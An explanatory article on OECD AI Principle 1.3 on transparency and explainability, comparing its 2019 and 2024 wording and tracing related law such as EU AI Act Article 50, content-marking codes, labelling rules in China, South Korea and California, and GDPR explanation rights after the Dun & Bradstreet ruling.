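# OECD AI Principle 1.3: transparency and explainability

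## What the principle says and what changed in 2024

Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", is one of ten principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, most of them rich, that compares national policies and agrees on common standards. Five of the principles, including 1.3, set out values for anyone who builds or runs AI, and the other five advise governments on policy. The Recommendation uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations with an active part in the life of an AI system, including those that only deploy or operate one. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should give people meaningful information so that they understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing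 with one, can understand an output that affects them, and can challenge an output that harms them.

The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. It changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the rest of the text, including Principle 1.3, on 3 May 2024.

### Legal status and origins

The OECD AI Principles are part of an OECD Council Recommendation, which is not legally binding, unlike a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. The OECD calls a Recommendation a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. Adherents are the OECD's members and any non-members that have signed up. The Council recommends the principles to Adherents, and in a separate clause it calls on all AI actors, including software companies that never agreed to the text, to follow the principles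 according to their roles.

Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They were the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD itself. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the five-year review that led to the revision, recorded 46 Adherents by December 2023. The eight non-members were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. After the revision, the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counted 47 jurisdictions, now including the European Union. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, bringing the number of non-OECD adherents to ten, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard,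 Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The total is therefore 48 if the ten include the EU, as the earlier figures imply.

The text took about a year to write. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital economy policy agreed to form a group of experts. The group grew to more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not members of the OECD. The OECD's paper on the group's deliberations presents a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. The committee, made up of government delegates, then drew up the Recommendation from the group's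 final document and approved a draft in mid-March. The Council adopted it two months later.

The G20, the forum of large economies, took up the principles within weeks. Its trade and digital ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June 2019 and issued a set of G20 AI Principles, which Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* describes as non-binding and drawn from the OECD's text. In the annex to the ministers' statement, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five values, which include Principle 1.3, but only "takes note of" the five policy recommendations. In a later statement, published in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, the G20's digital ministers each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", a phrase that leaves a government free to do very little. Still, the G20 brought the 2019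 wording to China and India, neither of which was among the Adherents that the OECD listed in 2024.

### The two wordings

In both the original and 2024 versions, Principle 1.3 opens by stating that AI actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure, and should provide meaningful information that is "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". These qualifications apply to all four aims. The table compares the aims in the original text with those in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

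| Aim | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| i. General understanding | Foster "a general understanding of AI systems" | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| ii. Awareness of interaction | Make people aware that they are interacting with AI, "including in the workplace" | Unchanged |
| iii. Understanding an output | Enable affected people "to understand the outcome"; no particular information named | "Where feasible and useful", give plain information on "the sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind a "prediction, content, recommendation or decision" |
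| iv. Challenging an output | Enable adversely affected people to challenge the outcome, on the basis of plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it | Give information that enables adversely affected people to challenge the output; no particular information named |

The largest change is that plain information moved from point iv to point iii. In 2019 it was meant for people who wanted to contest a result, but since 2024 it has been meant for people who want to understand one. This is a larger group, because point iii covers everyone affected by an AI system and point iv covers only those adversely affected. The list of things to explain now also includes the sources of the data and, among the outputs, "content". The Council had added that word to its definition of an AI system in 2023 to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces text, images,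 sound or video.

Other edits have the opposite effect. "Where feasible and useful" is a new condition, and the text does not specify who judges feasibility or to whom the information must be useful. The 2019 wording joined factors and logic with "and", while the 2024 list ends in "and/or", so an AI actor can argue that one item is enough. Replacing "outcome" with "output" aligns the principle with the definition of an AI system, but it may also narrow the principle's scope slightly. For example, a credit score is an output, but the higher interest rate that a bank clerk then sets is an outcome, and it counts as an output of the system only on a generous reading.

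Giardini and Fritz (2024) describe two of the changes backwards in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, a note published on the day of the revision. They write that the call for plain information now relates to challenging AI outcomes and no longer to understanding them, but the official texts show the reverse. They also write that the terminology moved from "output" to "outcome", when it moved from "outcome" to "output".

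The OECD briefly explained its revision of Principle 1.3 in the 2024 report. It found that most national strategies and ethical frameworks name transparency and explainability among the properties of trustworthy AI, but that putting them into practice is complex. It concluded that the principle remained relevant and "could benefit from some clarifications" on three kinds of information: about AI systems in general, for people affected by a system, and for people negatively affected by its outputs. These correspond to points i, iii and iv, the three that changed. The report does not explain why the Council added the words "where feasible and useful" or removed the factors and the logic from point iv. The OECD presents the changes as clarifications, so whether they also weakened the principle has to be judged from the wording alone.

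### Challenging an output after the revision

Suppose a bank's scoring system rejects a woman's loan application. Under the 2019 wording, the bank should give her plain information on the factors and logic behind the refusal so that she can challenge it. Under the 2024 wording, it should do so only where this is feasible and useful, but should in any case give her information that enables her to challenge the refusal.

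She looks worse off when point iv is compared with its earlier version, which specified what she should learn and required plain language. The current version does neither. The bank could send her a postal address and a deadline for complaints and claim that it had given her information that enables a challenge.

On a more hopeful reading, the revision separated challenge from explanation, so that an opaque model no longer rules out both. The new condition, "where feasible and useful", opens point iii but isn't repeated in point iv. If the bank uses a model that nobody can explain, it may have an excuse for not explaining the refusal, but not for denying the applicant the means to contest it.

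The grammar supports this reading, but the comparison with 2019 does not. Point iv had no feasibility condition in 2019 either, so the revision did not remove one. It added the condition to the information about factors and logic, which the applicant could previously expect without it, so on the wording alone she has lost something. Point iv also still has limits, since "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art" apply to it.

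How much she has lost depends on how "enable" is read and on the kind of challenge she wants to make. If the bank has her income wrong, she needs to see the data it used. If she wants a person to look at the case again, she needs to know little more than that a machine decided it and which office to write to. But if she believes the system marked her down for her postcode, she cannot argue the point without knowing the factors and logic behind the decision. In that case, the purpose of point iv, which is to enable a challenge, calls for much of the information that its wording left out.

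The OECD's own commentary tends to support this last view. In the rationale on its website, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability still entails easy-to-understand information that can enable people to challenge an outcome, "notably – to the extent practicable – the factors and logic" that led to it. The rationale therefore keeps the link between explanation and challenge and still names what should be explained. But "to the extent practicable" is a feasibility limit, and it applies to the information that a challenger needs, so the rationale fits neither the gloomy reading nor the hopeful one. It also has modest authority, since it is not part of the text that the Council adopted, and its use of the old word "outcome" throughout suggests that much of it predates the revision.

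Principle 1.5, on accountability, also gives the applicant some help. AI actors should ensure that data, processes and decisions are traceable, so that they can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. A bank that keeps such records has information to disclose when she complains. The Council moved the traceability passage here from the principle on robustness in 2024. It describes all the principles as complementary, to be read as a whole.

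### Disclosure, transparency and explainability in the OECD's rationale

The OECD's rationale for the principle is more useful for understanding its terms. The OECD notes that "transparency" has several meanings. The first is disclosure, which means telling people when AI is making a prediction, recommendation or decision, or when they are talking to an AI agent such as a chatbot. Disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction. For example, a notice that software has screened a job application might matter a great deal, but nobody would benefit from a notice that software has corrected the spelling in a letter. The OECD adds that the spread of AI may make disclosure less desirable, effective or feasible in some cases. This caution is sensible, but companies reluctant to disclose their use of AI could cite it, and the rationale gives no test for deciding which interactions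 are important.

Transparency in the wider sense means that people can understand how developers build and train a system, how it operates and how an organisation deploys it in a given field, so that consumers, for instance, can make better-informed choices. It also means being clear about what information an AI actor provides and why. It generally does not require disclosure of source code, other proprietary code or proprietary datasets. The OECD's reasons are that such material may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and that intellectual property law, including trade secret law, may protect it. The first reason is persuasive for the loan applicant, who could do nothing with a million lines of code, but much less so for a regulator or an expert she might hire. The second reason concerns protecting the owner and has nothing to do with understanding. Transparency also involves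 public debate, and dedicated bodies where necessary, to spread general understanding of AI and increase "acceptance and trust". Acceptance is an odd goal for a principle about information, since a better-informed public may well be less accepting of AI.

Explainability is narrower. It concerns one outcome and the people whom that outcome affects, and it means enabling them to understand how the system arrived at it. The rationale lists several forms that an explanation can take:

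- the main factors in a decision, or the ones that determined it;
- the data, logic or algorithm behind the specific outcome;
- the reason why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome.

The last of these is probably closest to what people want to know when they are refused a loan that a neighbour with the same salary gets. The AI actor may choose the form that suits the context, as long as the explanation lets people understand and challenge the outcome and respects data protection.

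The OECD also describes possible drawbacks of requiring explainability. For some kinds of system, the requirement may mean reducing the variables to a number that people can understand, which can lower accuracy on complex problems with many dimensions. It may also harm privacy or security, or add costs that small firms bear less easily than large ones. The OECD presents these trade-offs only as possibilities, and its rationale cites no measurements of how often they arise or how large they are. They are still the best available clue to what "feasible" in point iii is meant to cover.

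### How the text can reach law

Nobody can enforce Principle 1.3 itself. The Recommendation provides for no complaints, inspections or penalties, and it gives no legal rights to someone who gets no explanation from an AI actor. The principle gains legal force only when a government writes it into new or existing law. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* presents this as a strength, arguing that non-binding principles let each government adapt them to its own circumstances at a pace it can manage.

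The Council checks progress mainly through periodic reports from the OECD's digital policy committee. The committee must deliver the next one by May 2029, within five years of the revision. After that, it must report at least every ten years, which is a long interval given how much AI changed between 2019 and 2024.

The 2024 report also shows how little such a review can establish, because it rests largely on what governments say about themselves. National contact points enter their policies in an OECD database twice a year, and by January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD added a questionnaire in December 2023, but the report's charts of opportunities and risks draw on only 17 and 7 respondents respectively. For Principle 1.3, the report concluded that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents", the same wording it used for each of the other nine principles.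 The evidence is a list of examples, including Helsinki's and Amsterdam's registers of the algorithms they use and a Spanish law on algorithms that influence working conditions. Some of the examples were still bills, such as Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The report does not assess whether these measures helped anyone understand or challenge an output.

The newer OECD.AI Index does not fill the gap. Its technical paper, released on 19 February 2026, describes a composite measure of how far countries have carried out the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators (OECD, 2026, foreword). The OECD harmonises the data, estimates missing values, puts the indicators on a common scale, then weights and aggregates them. On an earlier project page, *AI Index*, the OECD had promised a framework built on all ten principles, but the published version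 has five components, one for each of the five recommendations to governments, and none for Principle 1.3. A country could therefore score well on research funding, computing infrastructure and skills even if its citizens received no explanations. The index covers only OECD members, and the OECD warns that it is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation.

For the 2024 review, some Adherents reported that their main difficulty was turning high-level principles into practical measures, followed by limited technical knowledge and limited money. Several told the OECD that the principles would not suffice without regulation or other measures. In response, the OECD has written due diligence guidance to help companies apply both the AI principles and its older guidelines for multinational enterprises. By mid-2026 it was also promoting an AI Policy Toolkit for governments on its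 *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

Many laws now contain duties that resemble Principle 1.3. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, sorts these duties into three groups. Watermarking requirements apply to the output itself, disclosure requirements oblige AI actors to provide information unprompted, and information rights let people ask for it. The scheme is useful, but it has no separate group for the challenge in point iv. A right to information may help someone contest a decision, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider it. Digital Policy Alert describes all these rules as implementing the principle. That can only mean that their contents match it, because the comparison includes three Chinese regulations and China is not an Adherent.

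Similarity between a law and Principle 1.3 is weak evidence that the principle influenced the law, because some of the laws the OECD cites under the principle are older than it. France required transparency about government algorithms in its Digital Republic Law of 2016, and the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, in which the OECD finds a "right to explanation", in the same year. The OECD may have borrowed from these laws. The evidence of influence is better for policy documents. The OECD reports that the British government based its cross-sector AI principles on the OECD's, that Israel drew on them for a draft policy, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye used them in national strategies. But the British and Israeli principles, like the OECD's, are not binding, and the OECD credits its principles as a set without tracing any particular duty to Principle 1.3.

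The Recommendation's most solid link to binding law is its definition of an AI system, rather than Principle 1.3. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use that definition, as updated in 2023. It settles which systems the laws cover, but does not show where legislators found the duties they imposed, such as the duty in Article 50 of the AI Act to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The OECD lists the Act's transparency obligations as an example of progress on Principle 1.3, but presents no evidence that the drafters took them from the principle.

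## Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content

Under point ii of Principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware of their "interactions with AI systems, including in the workplace". The simplest way is an interaction notice, which is a statement that a person is dealing with an AI system, such as a line at the top of a chat window. Two other measures are also often called "AI disclosure". Marking puts a machine-readable signal into AI-made content, such as an invisible watermark that software can detect. A label is a visible or audible notice that a picture, recording or text is AI-made or AI-altered. Someone who sees an AI-faked photograph of a flood on a news site is not interacting with an AI system, so an interaction notice would not help. That person needs a label or, failing that, a mark and somebody who checks for it.

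Point ii covers only interactions with AI systems, so it does not apply to her case. The rest of the 2024 text offers little support for content labelling. The OECD added "content" to the outputs in point iii, but that point is about explaining what led to an output. It also added a clause to Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, about mechanisms to strengthen information integrity, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression. Marks and labels are obvious candidates for such mechanisms, though the clause mentions neither. A government that requires them can fairly claim to act in the spirit of the principles, but the text does not explicitly call for them.

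### The four duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires all three measures. It divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. The most detailed interpretation of the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

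| Paragraph | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers, to people who deal directly with the system | Build the system so that it gives an interaction notice | AI use is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers, to anyone who may come across the output | Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text, and make the marks detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
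| 50(3) | Deployers, to people exposed to the system | Tell them that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in operation | None beyond crime-fighting |
| 50(4) | Deployers, to the audience | Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works; no duty for text under human review and editorial responsibility |

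Each paragraph also exempts lawful uses against crime, but a chatbot that the public uses to report offences must still disclose that it is AI.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires the company that built a chatbot, not the shop that rents it, to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the conversation starts. The Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases. It wants reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions, and it wants the system to disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that "Services on this website use AI". The Commission also warns against showing so many banners that people stop noticing them. This is close to the OECD's view that disclosure should be in proportion to the importance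 of the interaction.

The exception for obvious AI use matters most, because a broad reading of it would leave the duty with almost no effect. It applies when the interaction would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that resembles the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first identifies the system's likely users, including unintended users it could have foreseen, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. In the Commission's view, the exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but not a helpdesk chatbot or a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real one. The Commission reasons that people may know that chatbots exist and still not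 recognise one.

The exception for obvious AI hardly covers consumer products, because the Commission does not let providers rely on it where a system's users include children, elderly people or others to whom the AI would be less obvious. Even a very famous chatbot would therefore need a notice. This is hard to reconcile with a legal test based on a well-informed and observant person, and a court might be more lenient. The Commission's position is easier to defend as policy, since an unnecessary notice does almost no harm, while a missing one can leave someone confiding in a machine they take for a nurse. The Commission does accept that the AI is obvious when trained staff use an internal assistant. This is compatible with point ii of the OECD principle, which singles out the workplace, as long as the training really does make staff aware that they are dealing with AI.

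Article 50(3) covers people who are exposed to an AI system without using it themselves. If a museum uses cameras to sort visitors into age groups, it must tell them, and the Commission suggests a notice at every entrance to the room. Article 50(3) does not require the museum to explain why it sorts them, though data protection law may.

Article 50(4) requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-made text. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake but an image of an elephant driving a car cannot. Text needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance, which includes checking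 the facts and not just the spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The largest gap in Article 50(4) is that the Act does not bind deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A platform that only carries the content is not a deployer, so Article 50(4) does not bind it either. A supporter's deepfake of a candidate could therefore reach millions of voters unlabelled without breaching Article 50(4). The provider of the tool must still have marked the deepfake, which is one reason marking matters even though viewers cannot see it.

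Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed only the marking duty, until 2 December 2026, for generative systems already on the market before 2 August. Providers and deployers do not have to mark or label older output, except that older text needs a label if it is first published after 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority.

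### How the Code of Practice combines metadata and watermarks

Article 50 leaves open how to mark or label content, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Six independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release on the final text, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though signing it is not conclusive proof.

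The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) take the view that no single technique meets all four requirements for content that can spread online, so they ask for two layers of marking in most cases.

The first layer is signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The provider records that the content is AI-made or AI-altered, adds the time, and signs the record with a cryptographic key so that later tampering can be detected. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from, is the only existing technology that fits this description. The signature protects against forgery, but it can't stop someone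 from removing the record. For example, a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the metadata.

The second layer is an imperceptible watermark, which the provider embeds in the content itself, for example through tiny changes to the pixels. The Code's drafters want it to withstand cropping, compression, screenshots, and even printing and scanning. Only a matching detector can find the watermark, so providers must offer one free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. IPTC points out that fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each company's tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

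Text is hard to mark under this scheme because plain text on a website or in a chat cannot carry metadata. It gets only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) get no mark at all. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as researchers and journalists. A wrong result could, for example, lead to a student being falsely accused of using a chatbot.

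The Code is weaker on testing. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories to demonstrate low error rates but don't specify a number. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, subject to review by the authorities. The Code is more specific about labels. Deployers can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent, placed where people notice it without clicking. Audio deepfakes open with a spoken disclaimer. The label indicates the content's origin and is not meant as a judgement on whether people should trust it.

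According to the European Commission (2026), the Code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image company Black Forest Labs signed the marking section. The image generator Midjourney and the software company Adobe are not on the list. Signatories of the labels section include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and many small agencies. Companies that do not sign are still bound by Article 50 and must show the authorities by other means that their methods are good enough.

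### China, South Korea and California

*AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) described national rules on AI transparency as a patchwork, and the laws that have taken effect since support that description.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to add a label and a metadata mark to AI-made content. Online platforms must check uploads for the mark and warn users about content that carries it, or that lacks it but looks AI-made. Users who post AI-made content must declare it. The EU's AI Act only encourages platforms to preserve marks and places no disclosure duty on private users.

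South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. They must also indicate that generated output is AI-made, and do so clearly when the output is hard to tell from reality. The fines are small, at up to 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing them.

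California has addressed different problems with separate laws. Since 2019 it has prohibited the use of online bots that hide their artificial identity in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. Since 1 January 2026 its companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required a notice that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, with a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. The state's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible disclosure, and supply a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. The legislature postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

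The EU, South Korea and the United States adhere to the OECD Recommendation. California, as a state, cannot adhere separately. China does not adhere, and its rules on AI-made content are more demanding than those of the EU, South Korea or California.

### An agent on the telephone, a polished letter and a silent screening

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, telephones a bakery to order a cake for its user. The baker is interacting with AI at work, so point ii and Article 50(1) both apply. The Commission wants the agent to say in words, at the start of the call, that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is calling, since a distinctive tone is not enough. Because the agent's provider cannot know in advance who will answer, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The notice is more useful to the baker than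 to most chatbot users, because she did not choose to use the agent and has no screen to look at.

A letter that a person drafts and AI polishes is treated in nearly the opposite way. The recipient is dealing with the sender, and Article 50(1) does not cover AI output that a human passes on. Correcting grammar or lightly improving the style counts as standard editing, so the AI provider need not mark the text. If the AI changes the letter's style, structure and meaning, or writes all of it, the provider must mark the text, but the sender does not have to label it because private correspondence is not published text. This seems right for a complaint to a gas company. A widow may disagree if she learns that a chatbot wrote a friend's condolences, but neither the OECD nor the EU has tried to regulate such cases.

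The most troubling case is a job applicant screened by software that never interacts with her. On its plain wording, point ii doesn't cover her. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't either, because the Commission requires a two-way exchange and excludes decision-support systems that work in the background. She is protected by Article 26(11), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. That duty follows the separate timetable for the Act's high-risk rules. The OECD's rationale is broader than the wording of its principle, since it counts telling people that AI is making a prediction or decision as disclosure. This breadth is needed because an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to ask for the explanation in point iii or bring the challenge in point iv.

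### Experiments on notices and labels

A notice can greatly change people's behaviour. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A voice chatbot that did not disclose that it was a chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers thought the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The study is old, and people may have grown more used to talking to machines, but it shows why telephone sellers are unlikely to volunteer a notice.

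Labels on arguments seem to have much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the messages.

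In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested the effect of AI labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and arose largely because readers assumed that AI had done all the work.

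The results are compatible, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have little besides the source to go on when they see only a headline. The second result is the bigger problem for regulators, because the label made true stories somewhat less credible. It also suggests that telling people how much the AI did could help. The EU's Code encourages deployers to add "generated" or "modified" to the icon but does not require it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions user tests in several member states that made the labels clearer, but how well people understand a label is separate from what they believe after seeing it.

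### Partial coverage and the case for invisible marks

Few widely used image generators adequately labelled deepfakes before the EU's duties began in August 2026. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 such generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (2025) and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The audit provides a baseline but does not measure compliance since the duties began.

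Critics object that partial labelling can be worse than none, because people may take unlabelled AI-made pictures for genuine. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when only some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, readers found the unmarked false ones more credible. AI labels may not work in exactly the same way, but the mechanism is plausible. Coverage under Article 50 will be partial because it exempts private users, reviewed text and deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, and because forgers will not label their work whatever the law requires.

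Marking is useful even when no reader sees it, because a platform's software can find the mark and add a label that the uploader left out. The Commission expects very large platforms to use marks this way to meet their separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to assess and reduce risks such as election disinformation. Fact-checkers and researchers can also look for marks.

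This answers the objection in the ordinary case, where somebody shares a picture from a mainstream tool without thinking about labels, but not where a determined forger chooses a tool that adds no marks or tries to strip them out. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, would help with forgeries, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged it too immature to require. Finding a mark is therefore good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but finding none is very little evidence that a camera took it. Providers should word their detection results accordingly, or people may assume that unmarked pictures are real, which is the mistake critics fear labels will encourage.

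## Explaining an output so that people can challenge it

People learn from an interaction notice that software is involved, but not why a decision went against them. Points iii and iv of Principle 1.3 cover understanding and challenging an output, and an organisation can satisfy either one without the other. A bank could send a rejected applicant a complete account of how it scored her and then refuse to review her case. If it instead offered her an appeal without giving reasons, she could write little beyond a general claim that she is good with money, and a reviewer with the same file would probably confirm the refusal.

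### A loan refused by ten points

Suppose the bank from the earlier example lends to anyone who scores at least 70 points. The applicant gets 45 points for her income and 30 for her payment history, and loses 15 for existing debt:

45 + 30 − 15 = 60

The bank deducts one point for every €1,000 of debt, and its records show that she owes €15,000. She actually owes €5,000, because she has repaid a €10,000 car loan, but the lender never reported the repayment. With the correct figure, she would lose only 5 points, reach 70 and get the loan.

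The OECD's rationale lists several forms of explanation. The table shows what she would learn from each and how much it would help her contest the wrong record.

| Form | What the bank could tell her | Use against the wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | Income, payment history and existing debt made up the score | Little: debt counted, but she doesn't know what figure the bank used |
| Determinant factor | Existing debt took her below the threshold | She knows where to look |
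| Data | The bank recorded debts of €15,000 | She can see the error and prove it |
| Logic | Each €1,000 of debt costs one point, and the threshold is 70 | With the recorded figure, she can show that the error cost her the loan |
| Similar case | Someone with the same income and payment history, but €5,000 of debt, scored 70 | She sees that debt made the difference, but may assume that her record is right |

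The first two forms are less precise than they sound. Income is the largest item in her score, so a bank could truthfully call it the main factor, even though it helped her. Debt is not the only possible determinant, because ten more points for income would also have got her the loan.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Here, a debt term of −5 would have brought her to 70. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because an organisation can give one without revealing its whole model. It is probably the most useful form for someone whose record is correct and who wants to apply again. But this applicant could take it as advice to pay off €10,000 that she doesn't owe.

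She needs the recorded figure, preferably with the name of whoever supplied it. The 2024 text helps her because it added the sources of data to the information in point iii. But if the record were right, she would have to challenge the rule itself, perhaps by arguing that a factor in the score disadvantages an ethnic group. Her own score sheet could hardly prove that, since such a pattern shows up only across many applicants.

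### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with explanation and challenge in separate articles. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

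Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *International Data Privacy Law* that it did not, noting that the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights.

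On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Merely sending her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

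The OECD's 2024 report placed the right to explanation in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union placed it in Article 15(1)(h), as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The two articles remain connected. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC emphasises that people need the explanation above all to contest a decision under Article 22(3).

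As Helbing summarizes the ruling, the explanation must let the loan applicant check that her data are accurate and that the bank processed them lawfully, so the bank would have to reveal the €15,000. The GDPR also gives her a general right to see her data and have errors corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had resisted disclosure by invoking trade secrets, which the OECD also gives as a reason for not disclosing code and datasets. Austrian law generally excluded access where disclosure would endanger a business secret, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible compromise, because the company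 benefits from secrecy and no longer makes the decision. But few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract, since the process is slow and expensive for the customer.

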